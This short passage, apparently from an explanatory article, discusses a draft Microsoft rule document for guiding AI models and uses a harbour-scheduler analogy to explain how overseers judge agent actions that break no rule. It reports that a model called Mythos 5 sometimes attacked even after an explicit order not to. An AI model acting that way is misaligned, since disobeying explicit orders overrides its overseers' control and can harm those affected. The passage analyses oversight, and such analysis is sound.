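When Microsoft published the draft, it had not trained any model on it, and it planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. How well models will follow it is uncertain. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after an explicit order not to, so an overseer who relies on a written rule should also limit what the agent can reach. Such a rule also doesn't help with actions that break no rule. If the scheduler has the authority to leave a berth empty and does so, the harbour master still has to estimate how likely the scheduler is to be right and how much he would lose if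 it were wrong.
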